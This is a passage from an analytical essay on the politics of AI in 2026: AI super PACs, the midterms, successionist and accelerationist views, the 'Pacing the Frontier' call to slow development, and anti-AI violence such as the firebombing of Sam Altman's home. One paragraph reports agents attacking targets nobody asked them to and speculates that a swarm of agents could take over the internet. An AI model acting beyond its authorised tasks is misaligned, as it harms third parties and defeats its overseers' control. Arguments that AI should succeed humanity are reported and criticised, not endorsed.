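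AI may have decided a few close races, but it more clearly affected what the winners promised. Ynet, citing Politico, reports that no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, and that 659 did in this election. Even some of Leading the Future's own candidates changed their positions. Donalds supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates the group helped most, said that AI could "destroy our kids".

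### Is opposition to AI becoming partisan?

In November 2025 opposition to AI had no "anchor in one party", as Weigel put it. In *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, Gold (2025) cited a Pew survey that found Republicans and Democrats nearly equally concerned. A year later McHugh, Sutton and colleagues wrote in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that "the techlash is blue", meaning Democratic.

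Among politicians, that is largely right. Trump wants America to be the AI capital of the world and has said that communities which reject data centres will be "backwards and poor". The Democrats who will lead congressional committees from January are promising to investigate AI companies, and the Cato Institute points out that voters in several states who called AI an important factor leaned towards the Democratic candidate. Issues often become partisan when a president takes one side, his opponents take the other, and voters without strong opinions follow their party.

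Voters have not yet divided much along party lines over data centres. Ohio has voted for Trump three times, but every Ohio community that voted on data centres chose to limit them. The Ohio political scientist Keith Durkin says in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that people in cities, suburbs and farming areas are similarly worried about electricity bills. Nationally, most Republicans oppose having a data centre nearby.

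Republican activists also want their party to change sides on AI. Amy Kremer, who helped organise Trump's rally of 6 January 2021, told the Financial Times that Republicans had bet on AI money and ignored their voters. In November House members from both parties set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which now has more than two dozen members. Leading Republicans might move towards their voters before the next presidential election, which would keep opposition to AI bipartisan. If they defend the industry because Democrats attack it, the gap between the parties in polls on AI will probably widen by 2028.

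Democrats are divided too. Building unions want the construction work that data centres bring, while teachers' unions fund Guardrails Alliance, one of the groups that target the industry's allies. Guardrails Alliance also helped a challenger defeat Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat from California.

### Europe, China and Israel

No other country seems to have anything like the American contest between AI super PACs, partly because few allow so much private money in elections. Ynet notes that the European Union regulated AI through its AI Act without a campaign-finance battle. The European Parliament passed the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with the main centre-right and centre-left groups both in favour. European companies and campaigners argue mostly about what the act should cover and when it should apply.

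Local fights over data centres also happen outside the United States. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a party that opposed a giant Meta data centre came first in the 2022 council election, and Meta dropped the project. Companies can move construction to countries where they expect less trouble. The Cato Institute cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a warning to American towns.

In China, according to Ynet, the Communist Party tightly controls algorithms and content while pushing ahead with new infrastructure, whether or not residents object. China has no competitive elections or legal opposition parties, so its people cannot form a Terran party even if many would like to. The absence of visible camps there is therefore weak evidence that people agree. China still matters for de Garis's forecast because a government that suppresses one camp could lead the other in a conflict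 between states.

Israel regulates lightly and encourages innovation. Ynet presents the American elections as a warning to Israeli technology companies and planners, which implies that the conflict has not really reached them yet.

### Whether the camps are a cleavage

The American camps clearly have organisations, one of the three parts of a cleavage, with committees, donors, professional staff and plans for 2028. Nine communities approved measures modelled on a proposal by Conserve Ohio, which hopes to put a constitutional limit on data centres to a statewide vote in 2027.

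Supporters and opponents of AI mostly do not form distinct social groups or have shared identities. Opponents of data centres include Black residents of Memphis, Ohio farmers and suburban homeowners with high electricity bills. This variety helps them win local votes but makes it harder for them to see themselves as one group with a common interest. Their neighbours who support AI often have the same jobs and send their children to the same schools. Few people have made opposition to AI part of their identity. People can belong to the AI Populist faction in Gage's guide without calling themselves AI Populists, and someone who votes to keep a data centre out of town may still use a chatbot at home.

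Workers who lose their jobs to AI could still become such a group, but the unions that might organise them disagree even about data centres. Bartolini and Mair expected organisations to come last, but the AI camps started with organisations and wealthy donors. These camps might shrink quickly if the donors lost interest. The local campaigns are more likely to last, because residents started many of them and the data centres will stay.

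The alliances that earlier forecasters predicted have appeared only in part:

| Forecast | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes (2004) | Religious conservatives and left-wing critics of technology oppose preemption together | Social democrats have not joined libertarians in support of AI |
| Hughes (2020) | Party politics is absorbing the issue | The more progressive party is the one campaigning against AI companies |
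| Fuller (2012) | People from left and right want proof of safety first, against libertarians who favour risk | They keep their old parties and quarrels |
| De Garis (2008) | A rich industry resists limits, and rivalry with China is one of its main arguments | The camps work inside existing parties, and hardly anyone campaigns for artilects |

Fuller came closest to predicting who would cooperate. Sanders and Bannon are roughly his communitarian and traditionalist, and Leading the Future resembles his alliance for taking risks. He expected the new division to replace the old one, but in November most people who agreed about AI still voted for opposite parties. Hughes was right in 2020 that an existing partisan conflict would draw in disputes over technology, though he expected the wrong party to defend technology.

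De Garis's scheme fits worst because it leaves out what most of these people want. Leading the Future's first advertisement for a Republican candidate, in Texas, talked about beating China with American technology and did not mention AI directly. Public First's donors include people who build some of the most capable AI systems in the world and want rules for building them. De Garis would have called both groups naive, and both would fall into the middle column of Faggella's matrix, where people expect very capable machines to remain tools. Their fight is the best-funded one over AI in America so far.

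## Whether any organised camp wants AI to replace humanity

The Cosmists in de Garis's 2001 draft would build artilects even if the machines might come to treat people the way people treat mosquitoes. Neither of the two big American super PAC networks is Cosmist in this sense. A few well-known scientists and technologists have expressed views close to the Cosmists', but it is much harder to find an organisation that works to put such views into practice.

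### What successionists have said

Some of the clearest statements in favour of replacement are as old as de Garis's forecast. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec described himself as an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last ...". He suggested ways to help the process along, and thought people should welcome their machine successors as the children of their minds.

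The most famous statement in favour of AI replacing humanity is second-hand. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes an argument at a party between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay that retells it. In Tegmark's account, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that restraining it would be wrong. Musk asked why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about, and Page accused Musk of favouring his own species. Musk has often repeated the story. But he and Tegmark have both campaigned against the view they attribute to Page, and there is no comparable account from Page.

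Richard Sutton has made the case openly. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists four premises behind his view that AI is the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe:

1. There is no global consensus.
2. People will eventually create true intelligence.
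3. It will surpass current human intelligence.
4. Power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents.

The fourth premise is doubtful. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb were presumably cleverer than most politicians, but politicians decided how to use it. Sutton could reply that the gap in intelligence between people and future machines will be far larger. Even so, the four premises support only a prediction, and someone can be sure of an outcome without welcoming it.

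Sutton does welcome the prospect of AI replacing humanity. In *The future of AI*, a summary of another talk, he concludes that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". His reasons are partly moral. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that they might eventually assert their place as humanity's successors. He does not seem to mean today's chatbots, since he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models mimic people and don't figure out what to do.

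Daniel Faggella has done the most to turn such views into a movement. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he interviewed Sutton for a podcast series on the "worthy successor", his term for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future. A machine that killed everyone and then did nothing of value would not be a worthy successor, which helps explain why Faggella, unlike de Garis's Cosmists, favours international controls.

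### Effective accelerationism

In 2022 several pseudonymous writers founded effective accelerationism (e/acc). One of them, "Beff Jezos", is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In their founding post, they argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems which capture and use more energy, and that intelligent civilisations are unusually good at this. They concluded that people should help civilisation grow, and said they had no particular loyalty to biological life as the form intelligence should take.

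This view is compatible with successionism but does not imply it. Someone can be indifferent to whether future minds are biological without wanting biological minds to disappear, and e/acc supporters later denied wanting to get rid of people. But if only growth and intelligence matter, it is hard to see how the founders could object to a machine civilisation that replaced humanity and grew faster.

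The British philosopher Nick Land gave the word "accelerationism" a much darker meaning in the 1990s. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile summary of an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, attributes to Land the view that capitalism is a process that ends in artificial superintelligence and human extinction. Lê thinks most people who call themselves accelerationists today believe something radically different.

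Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) named Land and Beff Jezos among its "patron saints", but it also insisted that technology and markets serve people. The rest of the manifesto is much better evidence of what Andreessen wants than the list of saints. He is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, so a reader who saw only that list might conclude that the network has a successionist purpose.

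### Expecting replacement without wanting it

Some people in the industry may expect humanity to lose control of its future but not want it to. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes how this could happen. If a company's AI systems could do research, negotiate contracts and run factories better than people, even people using AI, human managers would only slow the company down. Its owners would then have a strong incentive to step aside. If every industry did the same, markets might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

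Each owner in this story is only trying to keep up with competitors, and no one has to prefer machines to humans. The essay claims that many people in technology silently share this expectation. That would make the expectation important, but their silence makes the claim very hard to check. The essay's author doesn't see the prospect as good.

| Attitude | What someone who holds it thinks | Example | Would AI that always stayed a tool satisfy them? |
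|---|---|---|---|
| Welcoming succession | It would be good for AI to take over | Moravec, Sutton, and Page as Tegmark describes him | No |
| Expecting succession | AI will take over whether or not anyone wants it to | The "silent consensus" | Probably, though they doubt it will happen |
| Wanting fast progress | AI will make people healthier and richer | Leading the Future | Yes |

Only the first attitude is Cosmist, and only if the person would also accept human extinction as a possible consequence. Sutton combines the first two, which is one reason people argue about what he means.

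### How many people agree

No one seems to have a good measure of how many people want AI to replace humanity. Surveys mostly measure how likely people think extinction is, and someone who gives it a 10% chance may dread it or, at least in principle, welcome it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, does not show whether any of them want AI to replace humanity. Each participant received one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Participants also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be best for humanity, but someone could equally prefer faster progress because they want cures for people.

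Survey answers might offer indirect evidence. A researcher who gives disempowerment a 10% chance but an extremely bad outcome only 4% may think that losing power to machines would not be so terrible. A comment under the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggests that such answers are consistent if some people think severe disempowerment is good. But carelessness would produce the same pattern, especially with small probabilities.

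A larger survey asked 4,260 AI researchers how they thought AI would affect society. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), a team at University College London carried it out in the summer of 2024, before models that reason at length became common. Attitudes may well have changed since.

Public surveys have the same problem. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that in 2023, 47.9% of US adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 5.1% agreed with both, which is odd unless they imagined people deliberately using AI to destroy humanity. Agreement with a statement about extinction is therefore an unreliable guide to what people expect, let alone what they want.

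A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten estimated that 5 to 10% of people in AI development would find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The commenter gave no source, so the figure is a guess. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, counts how many speakers made each argument but does not poll them. Five argued that superintelligent AI could protect humanity from other threats, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Two argued that AI could reduce the risk of extinction by spreading life beyond Earth. Making the second argument does not imply wanting humans to die out, because it treats AI as insurance in case they do.

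A useful survey would describe one future in which very capable AI stays under human control, and another in which it takes over peacefully and humans gradually die out. It would ask respondents which is better, and then how much risk of a violent takeover they would accept to reach the second. Without such a survey, the best upper limit on the share of Americans who want AI to replace humanity is still the small minority who want superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

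### A symposium, a church and no candidates

Successionists have some organisation, though very little of it is political. Faggella held his "Worthy Successor" symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. One speaker was Brad Carson, who had helped found Public First and wanted AI to remain a tool. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that Faggella told Carson he was "in probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. An organiser might be expected to exaggerate his movement's support, so the remark is fairly good evidence that the movement is small.

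*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) claims that successionist ideas have gradually gained momentum. Its source for this appears to be the Vox article that describes the symposium, so the paper adds no independent evidence of growth. The paper also mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI godhead. Its founder, self-driving-car engineer Anthony Levandowski, closed it a few years later.

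None of the six factions in Gage's guide wants AI to replace humanity. She summarises Leading the Future's beliefs as the Tech Right's usual case against regulation plus a promise of abundance, and does not mention replacing people. A critic of the network would have had good reason to publicise such an aim if its donors or advertisements had declared one.

The companies also promise to serve people. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes Altman as writing in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them". Altman had a commercial reason to write this, because many workers were worried about their jobs. His statement is therefore better evidence of what the public wants to hear than of what OpenAI's staff believe.

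In November 2026, Axios reported that executives at top AI companies were pushing back against the view, which they said was common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also reported that an old product slide, revealed in a lawsuit, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he had consistently argued that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI.

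The report relied on unnamed sources, and competitors have an interest in making Anthropic look strange. Letting AI make some decisions is also far less than letting it replace humanity. But a "god" that ruled, even from a box, would make machines dominant over humans, and people could object to that even if they expected to survive.

Successionists in the industry may be keeping quiet, since an openly successionist company would probably lose customers. The lack of public statements is therefore only weak evidence that few people in the industry hold the view. It is much stronger evidence that successionists have little political force, because a camp that hides its purpose can't easily recruit voters or soldiers to it.

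### Builders who want to slow down

Many of the people building advanced AI have asked for a way to slow it down. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that later gathered 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems might then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development worldwide.

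The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several co-founders of Anthropic, and senior staff at Google. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

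The statement is milder than its supporters' language sometimes suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories also disagree about how urgent the problem is. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote of a "possible need" for coordination, while Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that people must slow down to survive. Since the signatories chose themselves and signing required very little of them, the statement shows that many builders want the option of slowing down, but not what most builders want or how much they would give up.

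In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

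In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He later came to think that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first. He said he did not want companies to stop training models.

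Other technology leaders agreed with parts of this. Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing and would match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk replied, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but also wanted open models to thrive, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

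Supporting pacing in principle commits a company to little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan, and that their industry was still investing heavily in more capable systems. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

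Still, these disputes are about speed, money and who should make the rules. Zuckerberg and Sacks did not object, as de Garis's Cosmists would, that slowing down would delay humanity's successors. Pacing also challenges Sutton's first premise, because its supporters hope to create some of the global consensus he thinks is missing.

### Whether accepting the risk makes someone a Cosmist

A simpler way to count Cosmists is to include everyone who accepts the risk of extinction and keeps building, since a good motive, such as curing cancer, would not help the people killed. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement calling extinction from AI a risk to treat as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war, and then continued to build more capable systems. By this count all three are Cosmists, whatever they think about cosmic evolution.

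The Terrans object that nobody agreed to the gamble. This objection applies to these builders as much as to true believers, because it does not depend on why someone takes the gamble. Obsolete makes a similar point about Amodei's support for democracy. It argues that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all, and that nobody voted to build it.

But builders can accept a risk of extinction without thinking that creating artilects justifies it. Suppose the head of a company believes that the chance of extinction is 10% if her company keeps building and 12% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. If she is right, continuing to build makes extinction less likely, so she has a reason to continue even if she doesn't value artilects for their own sake. The numbers are invented, and she has an obvious financial interest in believing them.

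A hypothetical ban on superhuman AI could distinguish a developer who is building AI only because of competition from a Cosmist. If every government agreed to the ban, inspectors could verify it, and the chance of extinction fell to 1%, the developer should accept it. A Cosmist would refuse, because he would see a permanent ban as a cosmic tragedy. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have at least asked for some of the tools that would make a weaker version of this ban possible.

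Amodei's answer is less certain, because competition is not his only reason for building AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone with that hope might accept a small risk of extinction even if no rival existed. They would still be taking the risk to benefit humans, and safer machines, a slower schedule or narrower medical AI could all improve the trade-off. Amodei also wrote that companies should pursue AI that builds better AI "very carefully, if at all". De Garis's 1989 definition of an artilect rests on self-redesign, so it is hard to imagine a Cosmist adding "if at all".

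The broad reading therefore covers people whom Terrans would have good reason to oppose, but it is a poor test of who holds de Garis's ideology. It would include thousands of engineers who might stop if everyone else did, and who are unlikely to fight a war for the right to build artilects whatever the consequences. Their stated willingness to slow down has not been seriously tested, because no government has yet offered them a worldwide limit that also binds their competitors. If they rejected a limit that inspectors could verify, the case for calling them Cosmists would be much stronger.

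## Whether the dispute has turned violent

De Garis expected people to burn robot factories and assassinate the heads of companies that build artificial brains, some time before any war. In April 2026, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with trying to kill Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Four days before that attack, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre. Journalists and researchers have linked several other cases to AI, though it played only a small part in some and probably no part in one.

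The table's last column rates how much AI seems to explain the attacker's choice of target. A strong link does not mean that the accused person is guilty.

| Date | Target | Harm | Alleged motive | Legal status | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022–Jan 2025 | A landlord, a married couple and a border agent (the "Zizian" cases) | Six deaths, including two of the group's associates | Mixed, including a dispute over rent | Prosecutors charged several people | Weak |
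| Nov 2025 | OpenAI staff in San Francisco | None, a threat only | Fear of superhuman AI | Suspect disappeared | Strong |
| 6 Apr 2026 | Ron Gibson's home, Indianapolis | No injuries | Opposition to a data centre | Attacker still unknown in June | Fairly strong |
| 10 Apr 2026 | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Fire at a gate, no injuries | Fear of extinction | Not-guilty plea to state charges | Strong |
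| 12 Apr 2026 | Perhaps nobody, on a street near Altman's home | No injuries | Unknown | Two arrests for negligent discharge of a gun | None shown |
| Apr 2026 | Technological targets in Italy | None, an alleged plan | Rejection of modern technology | One arrest in Rome | Unclear |
| May 2026 | A mosque in San Diego | Deaths | Ecofascism | Two attackers identified | Weak |
| June 2026 | A UFC fight at the White House | None, an alleged plot | Hostility to the government, among others | Criminal case against several suspects | Weak |

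### The attack on Altman's home

According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI's sworn account of the case, Daniel Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and threw a firebomb at Altman's property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

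Moreno-Gama was carrying a document in three parts. In the first, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who seemed to be executives and board members of AI companies, along with investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama also wrote that if he was going to tell other people to kill, he had to "lead by example". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) adds that he asked others to join his movement.

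He faces federal and state charges. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law treats a firebomb as a firearm. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, alleges that he tried to kill both Altman and a security guard, and the state charges could bring a life sentence. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported his not-guilty plea to the state charges in May.

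One of the main disputes is whether Moreno-Gama meant to kill anyone. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The fire did little damage, and officials had not said whether Altman was home. But if Moreno-Gama wrote the document, it is strong evidence that he meant to kill, because in it he described the attack as an attempt to kill and wrote to his victim as someone who would need a miracle to survive.

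The other dispute is about his mental health. Ward said the defendant had a history of autism and mental illness and was in an acute crisis. Jenkins replied in the spring that she saw no evidence of this, only someone who understood his mission and pursued it. By July her position looked weaker. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the court had heard of a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, although the defence had not yet asked for this. Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

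A person can have both psychosis and a political motive, and Moreno-Gama's fears closely match those of many people who are not mentally ill. But if his illness explains why he turned to violence, the attack is weaker evidence that the movement against AI is becoming violent, since most of its members share his fears without having his illness.

In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. A second conspirator would make the attack look more organised, but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

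Some reports called the attack domestic terrorism without qualification. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reported that federal authorities had given it that label. In the full statement, US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat it as terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. The condition matters because someone who attacks a chief executive out of rage or delusion may have no policy in mind.

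### Gunfire in Indianapolis and San Francisco

Early on 6 April 2026, a gunman fired at Ron Gibson's house and left a note on the doorstep reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had recently backed a data centre project that many of his constituents opposed. Neither he nor his son was hurt. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, observes that the note was the only immediate sign of a motive. The timing makes opposition to data centres the more likely motive, though someone with a private grudge could have written the note to mislead the police.

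An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the gunfire near Altman's home on 12 April had no connection to him, and that nothing suggested anyone had targeted his home. Many people assumed that the gunfire was connected to the firebomb because it came only two days later. The Week, quoting an article in Barron's, listed it with the attacks on Altman and Gibson as evidence that a backlash against AI had turned violent.

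The police account is also cautious. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) describes "possible shots fired" and a car carrying two people past a residence at about that time. Officers arrested a man and a woman for negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly rather than aiming at someone. OpenAI had good reason to take a second attack on its chief executive seriously, so its denial deserves some weight. This incident should not be counted as an attack over AI unless a court hears evidence of another motive.

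### Cases with other motives

The Zizians are a loose group named after the online pseudonym of the person usually described as their leader. Several came from the Bay Area's rationalist community, where fear of extinction from AI is common, and this is the main reason reports about them mention AI. The violence had other causes, and none of the dead was targeted for work on AI. In 2022 a landlord in Vallejo, California, survived an attack by tenants who owed him rent, and shot one of them dead. At the end of that year, an associate's parents were shot dead in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 someone killed the landlord before he could testify, and prosecutors charged an associate of the group with murdering a witness. Three days later, a border agent and another associate died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont.

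The Stop AI case is much more closely linked to AI but involved no attack on a company. Stop AI is a protest group that blocks the doors of AI companies and has always described itself as non-violent. In November 2025 it announced that one of its founders had assaulted a member who refused to give him money, and that he had renounced non-violence. The group expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to people who develop AI. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors, and the man disappeared.

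AI was at most one grievance among many in two of the other American cases. In one, Abrams reports, the FBI announced it had stopped a plot against a martial arts fight that the Ultimate Fighting Championship was holding at the White House. According to an affidavit, one suspect had been in contact with a religious, anti-government group whose complaints included data centres using up communities' water.

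The attackers at the San Diego mosque called themselves ecofascists, meaning they combined white supremacy with a belief in protecting nature. The Croatian news site tportal, drawing on the Guardian, reports that they also objected in their manifesto to AI-generated content and to Vice President J.D. Vance's ties to Palantir, a data-analysis software company. But neither objection explains why they attacked a mosque.

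In April, Italian police arrested an influencer in Rome who was known for encouraging a return to nature. Tportal reports that they accused him of planning attacks on technological targets, inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", who killed three people in a long campaign against industrial society. A follower of Kaczynski would presumably object to AI, but also to most other machines. The report is second-hand and places Moreno-Gama's arrest in Texas, so its details may be unreliable.

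### An ideology or part of other ideologies?

Researchers use the term "anti-technology extremism" to mean supporting or using violence against technology, its makers or its infrastructure. Mauro Lubrano, a political scientist at the University of Bath, wrote a book on it, *Stop the Machines*. Abrams quotes his view that it is a "cross-cutting ideological current", which people with different politics can adopt. For example, an ecofascist may attack a power line because he thinks industry is destroying his race's homeland, while an anarchist may attack the same line because it supplies a billionaire's factory. The German far-left group Vulkangruppe sabotaged a Tesla factory because its members considered Elon Musk a "techno-fascist".

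Jordyn Abrams of George Washington University's Program on Extremism argues that hostility to AI is becoming "a distinct worldview" that can contribute to violence even without an older ideology.

If AI did not exist, the San Diego attackers would still have hated Muslims, and the suspects in the White House case would probably still have hated the government. Gibson's attacker might have been just as angry about a rubbish incinerator. But on the prosecutors' account, Moreno-Gama would have had no reason to go to San Francisco. Lubrano's description therefore covers more cases, but Abrams is right that at least one does not fit it easily. Her claim is also quite limited, since a worldview can be distinct even if very few people act on it.

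She is less convincing when she writes that the violence is accelerating. Her evidence is a list of incidents rather than a count over time with fixed rules. Several happened within about three months, which is worrying, but editors and researchers were also paying far more attention to AI by then and may have noticed links that they would earlier have missed. The rules make a large difference even for the eight cases in the table:

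| Counting rule | Cases |
|---|---|
| Completed attacks in which AI or data centres seem to be the main motive | 2 |
| The same, plus threats and alleged plans against AI or technology in general | 4 |
| The same, plus cases in which AI or data centres are a minor grievance | 6 |
| Every case that somebody has linked to AI | 8 |

The strictest rule includes only the attacks on Gibson and Altman, in which nobody was hurt. The third rule also includes the killings in San Diego, and the fourth adds all six deaths in the Zizian cases. A writer using the loosest rule could report a wave of murders over AI while describing every incident accurately.

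### Why anger about AI might become violent

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, sorts grievances about AI into three kinds. Abrams summarises them as changes to the economic order, changes to the power of the state and other institutions, and damage to social and personal life. A translator who loses her income has a grievance of the first kind, a man whom the police watch with AI has one of the second, and a father whose daughter talks only to a chatbot has one of the third.

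Most people with such grievances never attack anyone, so Veilleux-Lepage adds two conditions that make violence more likely. One, the "accountability gap", is that it is hard to say who is responsible for a harm. The translator could blame her client, the company that sold the client its software, the developer of the underlying model, or the politicians who allowed it, and each of them can blame another. She may then have nobody to sue or vote out, and people with no obvious target for their anger can easily direct it at the most famous person in the industry. The other condition, the "tempo problem", is that the technology changes faster than governments can regulate it or remedy its harms.

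Polls suggest that many Americans feel this gap. Abrams cites one in which only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and another in which 31% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly. But the gap does not explain the shooting at Gibson's house well. He was an elected councilman who had openly supported a particular building, so residents knew whom to hold responsible and could vote against him.

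Fear of extinction does not fit neatly into the three areas either. It concerns everyone's future rather than a loss a person has already suffered, and better unemployment benefits would not reduce it. Veilleux-Lepage discusses it separately. According to tportal, he told the Guardian that people can be radicalised about AI without an extremist preacher, because technology executives themselves often describe the threat as enormous and existential.

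### Which attacks fit the Terran motive

If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, he is closer to a Terran than anyone else in the table, because he feared extinction, targeted the head of a company that was trying to build very capable machines, and wanted others to follow him. The former Stop AI member had campaigned on the same fear. Extinction seems to be the main concern in only these two of the eight cases.

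The attack on Gibson came from local politics, and a Terran would gain very little from stopping one building. If the accusation is true, the Rome suspect objected to far more technology than a Terran needs to, since a Terran can still value tractors and antibiotics.

Resentment of the rich and powerful is harder to separate from other motives. The Week reports that Moreno-Gama had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of a health insurance company in 2024. Some activists called Moreno-Gama a hero and also compared him to Mangione. His wording suggests that he took his method from the Mangione case, but his reason from the debate about AI. Many of his admirers may have cared only that the victim was a wealthy executive, so their approval is poor evidence of how many people would support violence to prevent extinction.

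So far, the people who allegedly turned to violence over AI were mostly motivated by fears for the world, for nature or for their neighbourhood. Job losses have not been a main motive, even though unemployment is one of the most common worries about AI. This may change if many people lose their work at once.

De Garis correctly predicted the kind of target, but he expected attacks to come later, once the public was close to panic. The alleged attempt on a chief executive's life came in the first half of 2026, before an election in which AI was still a secondary issue for most voters. The actions of one man, who may have been ill, are weak evidence of how a frightened public would behave.

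### What non-violent campaigners did

The best-known groups that warn about extinction condemned the attack on Altman at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), which carries an AP report. About two years earlier, Moreno-Gama had joined a forum on the chat platform Discord run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, and he had posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". Discord then banned him.

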